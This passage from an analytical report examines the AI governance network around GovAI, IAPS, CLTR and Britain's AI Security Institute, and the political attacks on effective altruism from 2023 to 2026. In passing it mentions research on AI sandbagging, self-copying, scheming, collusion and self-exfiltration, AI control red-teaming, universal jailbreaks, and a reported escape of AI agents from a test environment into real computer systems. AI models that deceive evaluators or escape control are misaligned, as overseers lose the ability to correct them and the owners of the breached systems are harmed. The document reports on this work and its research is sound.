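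The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, because a model that uses a lot of computing power can be harmless and a small one can be good at designing toxins. But a developer knows roughly where a model will fall relative to a threshold before training starts, when nobody can yet test what it can do. A threshold also spares smaller companies, because only expensive projects can reach it. It therefore makes more sense as a way to choose models for closer inspection than as a way to judge whether they are dangerous.

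Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Two of the papers listed on GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page deal with the falling cost of training. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold. As algorithms improve, models below the threshold can match earlier models above it. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation. GovAI has studied this shift too.

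President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but both thresholds are still in use. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, use 10<sup>25</sup>. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold from the revoked order, to decide which models it covers. GovAI planned to spend part of 2026 working on how companies could comply with the rules in California, New York and the EU.

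### Who put the thresholds there

The dates of the best-known papers suggest that researchers from this network did not write the thresholds into law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2024, after Biden had signed his order and the EU's negotiators had reached their deal. *Training Compute Thresholds*, another of Heim's papers, begins by noting that American and European regulators already use such thresholds. Heim joined RAND after the order was signed.

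Work done before the order is better evidence. Earlier in 2023, GovAI had answered requests for advice from the White House science office and an agency of the Commerce Department. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Leung and Anderljung co-wrote with others, appeared that July and argued for rules on the most capable models. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director. So people with ties to the network had proposals ready and were in contact with the officials who wrote the order.

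But officials had their own reasons to choose a threshold. A government that wants to regulate only the most advanced models needs some way to identify them, and few other measures are available before a model exists. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for such models in autumn 2023. A high threshold could serve as a compromise because it left almost every European developer outside the strictest rules. The EU negotiators might well have chosen one without any advice from longtermists.

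The network probably influenced the American threshold, but the evidence doesn't show that there would have been no threshold without it. The case for its influence on the European number is weaker still. The network's part in applying the European rules is better documented. Anderljung helped lead work on the code, and other GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Such work gets less attention than a number in a statute, but it can affect companies more because it helps decide what they have to do.

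### What the new employers wanted

GovAI's American agenda depended heavily on which administration it was working with. In 2024, under Biden, it dealt mainly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drawing up standards for managing the risks of frontier AI. In 2025, under Trump, it worked on how to promote AI exports and how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, a task set by the administration's AI Action Plan. Another project examined whether American companies could build data centres more cheaply in the United Arab Emirates. The sparse data available suggested that total costs were about the same. For 2026, GovAI planned more work on American competitiveness.

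Some of this is necessary for working with both parties. An institute that can help only one party loses its access when the other takes power. In Washington, GovAI alumni work at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and GovAI researchers have published proposals there. A longtermist could defend the paper on exports as a way to earn a hearing on more dangerous subjects, and an economist could defend the same paper as useful in itself.

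GovAI has also put catastrophic risk into terms that officials already use. Luca Righetti, one of its researchers, estimated in deaths and dollars how much harm AI could do by helping a lone attacker start an epidemic. He supposed that AI enabled an additional 10 per cent of people with science degrees to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. That comes to about 12,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, at a cost of around $100 billion.

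The two figures imply that each epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people and that each life is worth about $8.3 million, which is within the normal range for American government agencies. Six specialists and five expert forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain. Righetti's estimate is in a form that an ordinary cost-benefit test could use, as Shulman and Thornley had recommended.

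### Closed rooms and company access

Some of the changes are harder to observe because governments and companies are more secretive than universities. Academics can publish awkward findings freely, but civil servants need permission, and company employees may rely on confidential information for their best evidence. GovAI held its 2025 reception in Paris on companies' safety frameworks under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not who said it. The AI Security Institute runs exercises with national security officials to prepare for new AI capabilities. Closed meetings let officials speak frankly, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the community's assumptions.

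The institute also depends on the companies it tests. Beaumont (2025), its director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous. Their participation is also voluntary, so a company that disliked the institute's conclusions could make the next test harder to arrange. John Buyers, a lawyer, told Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, that Britain has no law written specifically for frontier models.

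This gives the institute a reason to be tactful, though it has still published unwelcome results. Beaumont reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of requests. A study with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Outsiders can't see whether the institute has held back more serious findings.

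GovAI faces a similar difficulty when it advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company will not accept and how it will avoid them. It takes no money from these companies, and in 2025 its researchers criticised a practice that some companies had adopted. Under this practice, a company may weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparable model without them, which is the danger FHI described in its 2013 model of an AI race.

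Dafoe's position is more delicate. He can try to improve DeepMind's policies from the inside, where an argument may have more influence than any report. But if he lost the argument, he would find it much harder than a professor would to say so in public. GovAI still lists him as an affiliate, so readers may also wonder whether GovAI would criticize DeepMind as readily as its competitors. Financial independence doesn't remove this concern, since researchers may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join.

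### The institute that stopped being called "Safety"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont later described the change as giving it a "clearer, more focused remit".

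The subjects that Kyle excluded mostly belonged to the ethics camp, so the change was less of a retreat from AI safety than the new name suggests. Work on catastrophic risk, including tests for loss of control, continued after the renaming in early 2025. That year, by Beaumont's account, the institute built a test for early signs that AI systems could copy themselves, and tried out ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. It also began a partnership with Google DeepMind on questions such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

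Sorting organisations by name alone would have moved the institute out of the camp just as it became more specialised in the camp's subjects. Names are also unreliable evidence because other organisations adopt new ones at different speeds. GovAI's report on 2024 uses the institute's new name when describing a conference that the two bodies held that November, before the change, but GovAI's staff page still had the old name in August 2025.

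The international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presents the change as a commitment to evidence. "Measurement" is also acceptable to governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is or that associate "safety" with regulation.

By late 2026 the government's language had changed again. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, and the Cabinet Office wrote that Leung would advise on "AI safety and security". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he hoped for a G20 agreement in 2027.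 The institute, still under its new name, had warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

### Did the ideas spread, or did they soften?

Prime Minister Burnham's warning about human control of AI is strong evidence that the ideas have spread, whoever persuaded him. He spoke after a series of attacks on government websites by AI agents, which may have done more than advisers to change his mind. But he could also turn to a government institute that had studied the problem for three years, and Leung had played a leading part in building it.

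The moves have also produced new safety research. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher who left DeepMind for the institute recalls expecting to give up technical safety work and advise on policy. Instead, the institute began its own research on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm even if a system has the wrong goals. At first no company had such defences, so one team of researchers simulated them while another team attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind, though the essay doesn't prove that the institute caused them to.

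People who think the ideas have softened can cite the jobs themselves as evidence. The official notice of Leung's appointment in 2025, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, gave her the task of helping Britain "unlock the benefits" of transformative AI and prepare for its effects. The notice used "transformative AI", a term longtermists had favoured, alongside the government's plans for economic growth. When Leung stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for a deal with Ukraine and "AI Growth Zones" as well as for the institute. Somebody who believes that faster AI development raises the risk of catastrophe could reasonably ask whether she had been adding to that risk as well as working to reduce it.

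That criticism assumes that safety researchers should oppose faster AI development, but Luke Muehlhauser had found that they disagreed about this long before the moves. A researcher who works on growth may therefore be acting on a view she already held when she took the job.

Legislation is a harder test, because passing a law demands more of a government than giving a speech. In October 2024 GovAI and CLTR held a workshop on the British government's forthcoming proposals for a frontier AI bill. Two years later there was still no law. Narayan, the minister, argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law prevented developers from training large models and the country lacked the data centres. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Buyers told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer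 who trains on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban. The government was also trying to build more data centres.

The law's absence shows that the researchers had limited power, not that they had softened their views. In 2025 GovAI published a report proposing a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain, so its researchers were still asking for regulation. If the moves did soften anyone's views, the evidence would be in advice that civil servants and company staff decided not to give, and almost none of that is public.

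## Effective altruism as a political target in Washington, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that prepares technically trained people for government jobs. Critics at the time feared that effective altruists were distracting Congress from regulating technology companies. Three years later the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for wanting too much regulation.

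### The Horizon fellows

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who worked briefly as an OpenAI contractor and then helped launch CSET. While hiring there, he found it easier to teach policy specialists the basics of AI than to take a risk on engineers who knew nothing about policy, and he wanted to give the engineers a way in. He describes the resulting fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview from the month after Politico's story. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, find an office that wants them, and work there full-time for one or two years. Most receive a salary of $105,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay people who work for Congress or a federal agency.

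*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's findings. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the committee behind a plan to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

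Those are facts about who paid whom. Politico also suggested that the fellows had close ties to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would delay near-term rules to restrain technology companies. Lazzaro writes that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship publicly and named congressional offices, executive branch offices and think tanks as possible hosts. Lazzaro names no bill that a fellow changed. A fellow who briefs a senator every week probably has some influence, since she chooses which facts to mention first, but showing it would require evidence about particular advice.

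Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had run the fellowship independently from the start, although Open Philanthropy incubated it and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, and fellows agree with their hosts what they will work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. One fellow had helped run a federal programme of free Covid tests, and others had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, a typical subject of the ethics camp.

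This answers the charge that a donor dictated policy, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence. Luke Muehlhauser explained in 2021 that Open Philanthropy paid for training partly because it did not yet know which policies to want. A funder in that position has no specific outcome to ask for, but it gains if some of the people involved in later decisions take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Horizon could therefore follow all its rules and still give Open Philanthropy much of what it hoped for.

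The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that in 2025 nine fellows worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. These placements don't fit a partisan scheme, though a network that wanted influence would have good reason to place people with both parties.

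The Examiner's main example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. National security hawks want the same limits for other reasons, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow's help.

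Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum and that the host organisation decides what each fellow does. A person close to the institute, speaking anonymously, added that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments, which is better evidence of scepticism than the anonymous claim.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry had a conflict of interest because it was inserting its staff into Congress. He treats Open Philanthropy's interests as the industry's. Export controls cost the chipmaker Nvidia sales, so a fellow who promoted those controls was hardly serving that part of the industry. The fellow's programme could still help OpenAI, but critics need to say whose interest a fellow served, and by what work.

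The programme continued despite the criticism. In July 2026, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised the 2027 cohort to students, with placements in Congress, think tanks and federal agencies. Applications closed on 30 August, about two weeks before the Trump administration began a new round of attacks on effective altruism.

### The British version

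Politico also published a story on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were influencing the AI agenda of Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) cites that story and reports an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. The Citizens examined the backgrounds of people on the taskforce, the government team that became the AI Safety Institute.

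Two of Byline Times's four main examples concern ordinary corporate ties. Matt Clifford's company had taken investment from two founders of DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. The other two concern effective altruism. David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to the movement, though Byline Times doesn't say whether this was research funding. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was living with its executive director. By 2023 that director was advising Christiano's research centre, which was a partner in the British government's AI summit.

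Christiano's case is a good reason to require disclosure. But Byline Times doesn't identify any taskforce decision that these relationships changed, and the ministry responsible did not respond to its questions. The article also says that effective altruism centres on "earning to give", but that is one of several career strategies the movement has promoted. Krueger is an odd example of a loyal insider, since he later pressed safety researchers on why they avoided outside review.

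### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI when he popularised the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". The journalist Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports a post of November 2025 in which he argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. His argument, which draws on the work of the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, goes roughly like this:

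1. A few rich donors linked to effective altruism have spent more than $1 billion on the risk of an AI catastrophe.
2. The money supports hundreds of organisations that look like independent voices but repeat one message.
3. Their publicity has turned Americans against AI.
4. The resulting regulation would handicap the United States against China.

The claim about donors is the best documented. Weiss-Blatt names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX as donors, and says Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. This information was already public because Open Philanthropy published many of its grants.

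Organisations that share a funder don't necessarily coordinate. Suppose ten institutes each study a bill to license advanced AI, without consulting one another, and five come out in favour. A foundation that worries about AI then funds those five. Its grantees all agree, although nobody has told them what to think, and a senator who hears only from them will believe that the experts are unanimous. There was no conspiracy, but she shouldn't count their agreement as five independent endorsements, because the foundation funded only institutes that favoured the bill. Sacks therefore has a reasonable point about how much weight such agreement deserves, even if he is mistaken about how it arose.

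Coordination would leave other evidence, such as a funder's instructions, shared drafts, an agreed publication date or a grant withdrawn after an unwelcome report. Researchers do sometimes coordinate, and the British submission that FHI, CSER and CLTR signed in 2021 was openly a joint effort. But Roytburg notes that Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories, non-profits and blogs that "share similar language but not necessarily coordination". Some of these groups want to pause AI development, while Open Philanthropy was funding technical research at companies building it. Muehlhauser also had trouble finding any policy goal that experts agreed on, which is hard to reconcile with a single message.

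As evidence that the donations affected public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the gap can't show what the donations did. Americans also had doubts about AI well before the recent publicity. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, more of them expected highly capable machines to do harm than good. Sacks could object that Moskovitz's foundation helped pay for that survey, though a polling firm collected the answers.

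Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that billionaires discuss. If he was right, the billionaires' publicity had not persuaded most people. He also argued that a risk isn't less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view that leaders across the political spectrum shared. The spokesperson said the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This defended the purpose of the grants, but the spokesperson did not address whether legislators can tell how many of the reports they receive had the same funder.

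Later versions of the accusation used larger numbers. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project. According to that report, a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, almost six times Sacks's figure. AI grants alone are unlikely to account for that total, since Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals. The report also gives a combined figure of $611 million for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. It adds that 99.8 per cent of the candidates were Democrats, which is not evidence of the safety organisations' politics. The blogger calls the presentation deceptive.

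Opponents of regulation also have an organised network. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry's lobbying in 2025 included $100 million committees, associated non-profits and advertising campaigns worth millions. Transformer is not a neutral source here, since Coefficient Giving funds it. But anyone who discounts research because one donor paid for several institutes should be equally sceptical of this network.

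### September 2026

The administration stepped up its attacks after AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warned about catastrophic risks and the pace of development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recorded the administration's response on 15 September. The table also includes an earlier attack by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary.

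| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Pete Hegseth, on X | "sanctimonious rhetoric"; "defective altruism" | Anthropic |
| 14 September | President Trump, to Nvidia's Jensen Huang | "The whole thing is a hoax." | The fear that AI will take over |
| By 15 September | Defense Department, on X | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Effective altruism |
| By 15 September | Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, on Fox News | "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" | Effective altruism and the push for AI safety |

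Trump also compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. Two days after Scribner's article, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was using internet memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The campaign's main argument was that the safety movement would make the United States fall behind China.

Hegseth's words came from a contract dispute, but Nolan and Forlini quote them without a date beside the September remarks, which makes them look like part of the same campaign. *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his message, in which he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful military purpose. Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful uses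 of AI for national security except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Neither exception depends on longtermism or a belief in human extinction, and a civil liberties lawyer with no interest in those ideas could ask for the same exceptions. Hegseth invoked effective altruism to explain a disagreement about contract terms. Scribner also notes that neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

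The dispute led Hegseth to direct his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September by two votes to one. Organisations that rely on government contracts or invitations from officials would have noticed how much a quarrel with the department could harm them.

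Nolan and Forlini suggest that effective altruism suits Trump as a target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, about 69 per cent were male and 75 per cent were white, and the average age was 32. Opponents can easily present such a group as an out-of-touch elite. Nolan and Forlini contrast this image with the Politico poll, in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They say that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began. A single poll can't show a trend, and the warnings from Altman and Amodei may have affected opinion more than any meme. But the poll does show that the administration was blaming a small movement for a fear that most Americans shared to some degree.

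In the quoted remarks, the officials named effective altruism and Anthropic, but not GovAI, IAPS, CLTR or Horizon. Researchers at these institutes were exposed to political criticism mainly through their history and donors.

### An accusation in detail

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, Wang (2026) tried to provide evidence of coordination. The article concerns the aftermath of an incident in which more than 1,200 experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into real computer systems. OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill in Congress. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*,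 an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

Wang calls this a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, and Wang traces their leaders and funders to the movement. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

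Several of the connections are weaker than they look:

- Wang notes that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. The fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley's time there.
- He says that both congressmen accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law forbids companies to give their own money to candidates for Congress, so the sums must have come from employees or from a political committee that they fund.
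- He links Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through a former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist. Crawford is best known as an advocate of technological progress, and has written about how his outlook differs from longtermism.

The same method would connect the *Stanford Review* to the Trump administration, because Sacks edited the paper as a student, but that connection wouldn't show that he had anything to do with Wang's article.

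The letter lists the non-profits that helped organise it, but Wang needs to show that effective altruists had planned the campaign and that the signatories were following their plan. Jobs, donations, forum accounts and shared funders can't establish that. The speed of the two bills is weak evidence too, because Obernolte's was an amended version of an existing proposal, and politicians often keep ideas ready for an event that makes them popular. The escape of the agents also gave people at AI companies an obvious reason to worry, whatever they thought of effective altruism.

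### Too close to the companies

In November 2026 effective altruism's critics attacked it from the opposite direction. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The magazine has also published an essay in which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy machines. Cremer and Kemp raised a similar worry about techno-utopian values in 2021, but they were criticising academics, who were not building such machines.

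There is substantial evidence that effective altruism has close ties to the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI, effective altruists took jobs at the leading companies, and the movement's charities may soon receive large gifts of Anthropic shares. Sacks and Williams could both be partly right, because some effective altruists campaign for strict laws while others work for the companies those laws would restrict. For governance institutes, these ties matter most when a recommendation would cost the companies money. GovAI, for example, has criticised companies' safety frameworks while some of its affiliates work at DeepMind.

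Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) made a related complaint from the left on 23 November. Effective altruists say they want to extend moral concern to distant strangers, but the article argued that their money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The charge bears on AI governance because training and research grants pay people within the field, whereas money for bednets is spent outside it. A defender would say that researchers' salaries pay for work that protects everyone else, but that depends on whether the research works, which is much harder to measure than deaths from malaria.

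The sharpest attack on Anthropic that month came from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

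People with such different views must have signed for different reasons, so the statement is poor evidence of what any one group believes. It is better evidence that no single "complex" with one message exists. The organisers belong to the AI safety camp by belief, subject and name. They published the statement just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the price of those shares would help determine how much money their field received.

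## Whether the organisations still identify with AI safety

The Center for AI Safety identifies itself with AI safety by name, but GovAI, CLTR and IAPS never have. Their names refer to governance, resilience and policy, so they could not drop the word "safety" as Britain's AI Safety Institute did. If they have moved away from the AI safety camp, the evidence has to come from their stated beliefs, funding, staff, research and how they describe themselves.

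### Results of the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the three organisations as they stood in 2025 and 2026.

| Test | GovAI | CLTR | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | Partly: expects "more extreme risks" from future AI | Yes: thinks misuse of powerful AI could do more damage than Covid-19 | Partly: warns of AI-assisted weapons and wants tests for scheming |
| Money and people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
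| Subjects | Partly: three of six workstreams in 2025 | Yes: AI and biological threats | Mostly: security of advanced AI, chips, international strategy |
| Self-description | No: a think tank on AI governance | No, but credits existential risk studies and effective altruism | No: a nonpartisan think tank on AI and national security |

All three organisations meet the test for funding and personnel. Each has received large grants from funders concerned with existential risk. CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. Toby Ord and Helen Toner sit on GovAI's board, and the board of Rethink Priorities oversees IAPS. CLTR's first two employees, announced together, were Jess Whittlestone, from Cambridge, and Gabriella Overödder, a former executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden. Although this is the most certain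 result in the table, it is the weakest evidence of what the staff think now.

Of these organisations, CLTR states its concern about extreme AI risks most clearly. On its About page, it warns that misuse of biotechnology or powerful AI would probably be more destructive than Covid-19, and it counts the handover of important decisions to AI among the extreme risks. GovAI is more guarded. In 2025 it wrote that it was looking ahead to "the more extreme risks" of general-purpose AI, but its last two annual reports do not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". It also attributes its policy advice to individual researchers, so it has no institutional view to assess.

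The failures in the last row reflect less change than they seem to, because GovAI has called its field AI governance from the start and CLTR's founders always presented their work as a matter of national resilience. Finding out whether the organisations have changed how they identify themselves requires comparing what they wrote at different dates.

### How GovAI describes itself

GovAI has described its purpose differently over the years. In 2019 it put transformative AI first, and in 2021 it wrote of supporting "the longtermist AI governance community". In its report on 2024, it said its mission was to help institutions "make better AI governance decisions". A year later, it wanted to help decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI".

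In June 2026, GovAI told applicants for a course on American AI policy that its newest mission had "stayed the same throughout" (GovAI 2026). The wording had changed, but the claim has some basis. The 2018 agenda by GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. The newest mission statement is closer to that language than the one it replaced, although it refers to "decision-makers" instead of humanity.

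GovAI's account of its origins changed more. In September 2025 its About page still mentioned Oxford and FHI as well as Yale. The course notice of June 2026 dates GovAI from Yale in 2016, then mentions the 2018 research agenda and the move to non-profit status in 2021. It omits Oxford and FHI, and the universities it lists as places where GovAI's people have worked are Yale, Stanford and MIT. The notice also doesn't use the word "safety", and its list of topics ranges from chips and energy to economic growth and competition between great powers.

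The notice's account is defensible, since the Yale group did come first. It most likely leaves out the Oxford institute because of its readers. The course is for congressional staff, federal officials and think tank researchers, and in Washington an American university makes a better impression than a defunct institute with a reputation for odd ideas. GovAI gives the same short history in *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, an advertisement that calls the fellowship "bipartisan" in its second sentence.

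The attacks of September 2026 can't explain the change, because GovAI had published the course notice three months earlier. Its annual report, from the start of the year, already gave 2016 as the organisation's founding date. Earlier attacks, such as David Sacks's complaint about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, might have played a part. But GovAI made little effort to hide its past. The same annual report mentions FHI in the chief of staff's biography, and Ord was publicly listed as a board member. GovAI also planned to update its branding and website in 2026, so some of the new wording may have come from a communications team.

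### IAPS and CLTR

IAPS changed its language more sharply. When Rethink Priorities launched it in 2023, its mission was "reducing risks related to the development & deployment of advanced AI systems". The following year, the EA Forum's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* said it worked to "understand and manage" those risks. Early in 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted that March, described the institute as a source of research that "enhances national competitiveness and mitigates emerging risks" while leaving room for innovation.

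IAPS's submission has three goals: to build trust in American AI, to keep advanced computing technology from foreign adversaries, and to prepare for changes in what AI can do. In it, IAPS assured the administration that it shared the President's vision of AI as an opportunity for America. IAPS did not mention extinction or existential risk, and used the word "catastrophic" only in a footnote quoting Anthropic.

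The detailed recommendations are much closer to the concerns of the AI safety camp, which the executive summary barely mentions. IAPS asked the government's standards agency, NIST, to extend its testing guidance to cover deception, scheming and "situational awareness", which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It also wanted tests for collusion between AI agents and for the ability to automate AI research. Its research priorities include ways to prevent "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control.

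IAPS proposed an "AI Center of Excellence" to test advanced models and develop standards, and said the government could create it by restructuring, rehousing or replacing the US AI Safety Institute. IAPS was apparently willing to give up the institute's name to keep its work going.

Some of what looks like an appeal to Trump continued earlier work. In 2023, under Biden, IAPS's compute governance team was already studying American controls on chip exports, and another team was studying China. The submission's proposals to stop chip smuggling and restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip built on that research. The emphasis on adversaries was new, but IAPS could draw on its existing research programme to support it.

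By late November 2026, IAPS was using bolder language, which does not fit a steady retreat from the safety camp's vocabulary. *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, the text of its homepage that month, covers AI from today's models to "potential AGI and superintelligence". The featured research includes a strategy for steering automated research towards safety and security, an idea close to the "differential technological development" that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The text has no date, so IAPS may have written it before the September attacks, but it had not taken it down.

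CLTR has changed least. CSER's early profile of CLTR's co-founder, *Sophie Dannreuther*, describes CLTR as a non-profit that connects policymakers with academics who work on "long-term challenges". In 2021 contributors to the EA Forum listed its subjects as AI, biosecurity and climate change. By September 2023 they had dropped climate change from the list, which brought CLTR's subjects closer to those of the AI safety camp, and they gave its mission as transforming "global resilience to extreme risks". CLTR has kept that mission. Whittaker quotes it in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* when describing CLTR's September 2025 report on how ready Britain was for serious AI incidents.

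In November 2026 CLTR's About page still named effective altruism among its sources of inspiration, for the movement's focus on important, neglected and tractable problems. It listed social justice in the same sentence, and existential risk studies and private-sector risk management above them. CLTR may not have made a deliberate choice to keep the reference after the Trump administration's campaign two months earlier. The page describes CLTR as having begun "five years ago", which dates the text to about 2024, and nobody may have reread it since. At the least, CLTR's readers in Whitehall had given it no pressing reason to remove the words.

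### What GovAI studies

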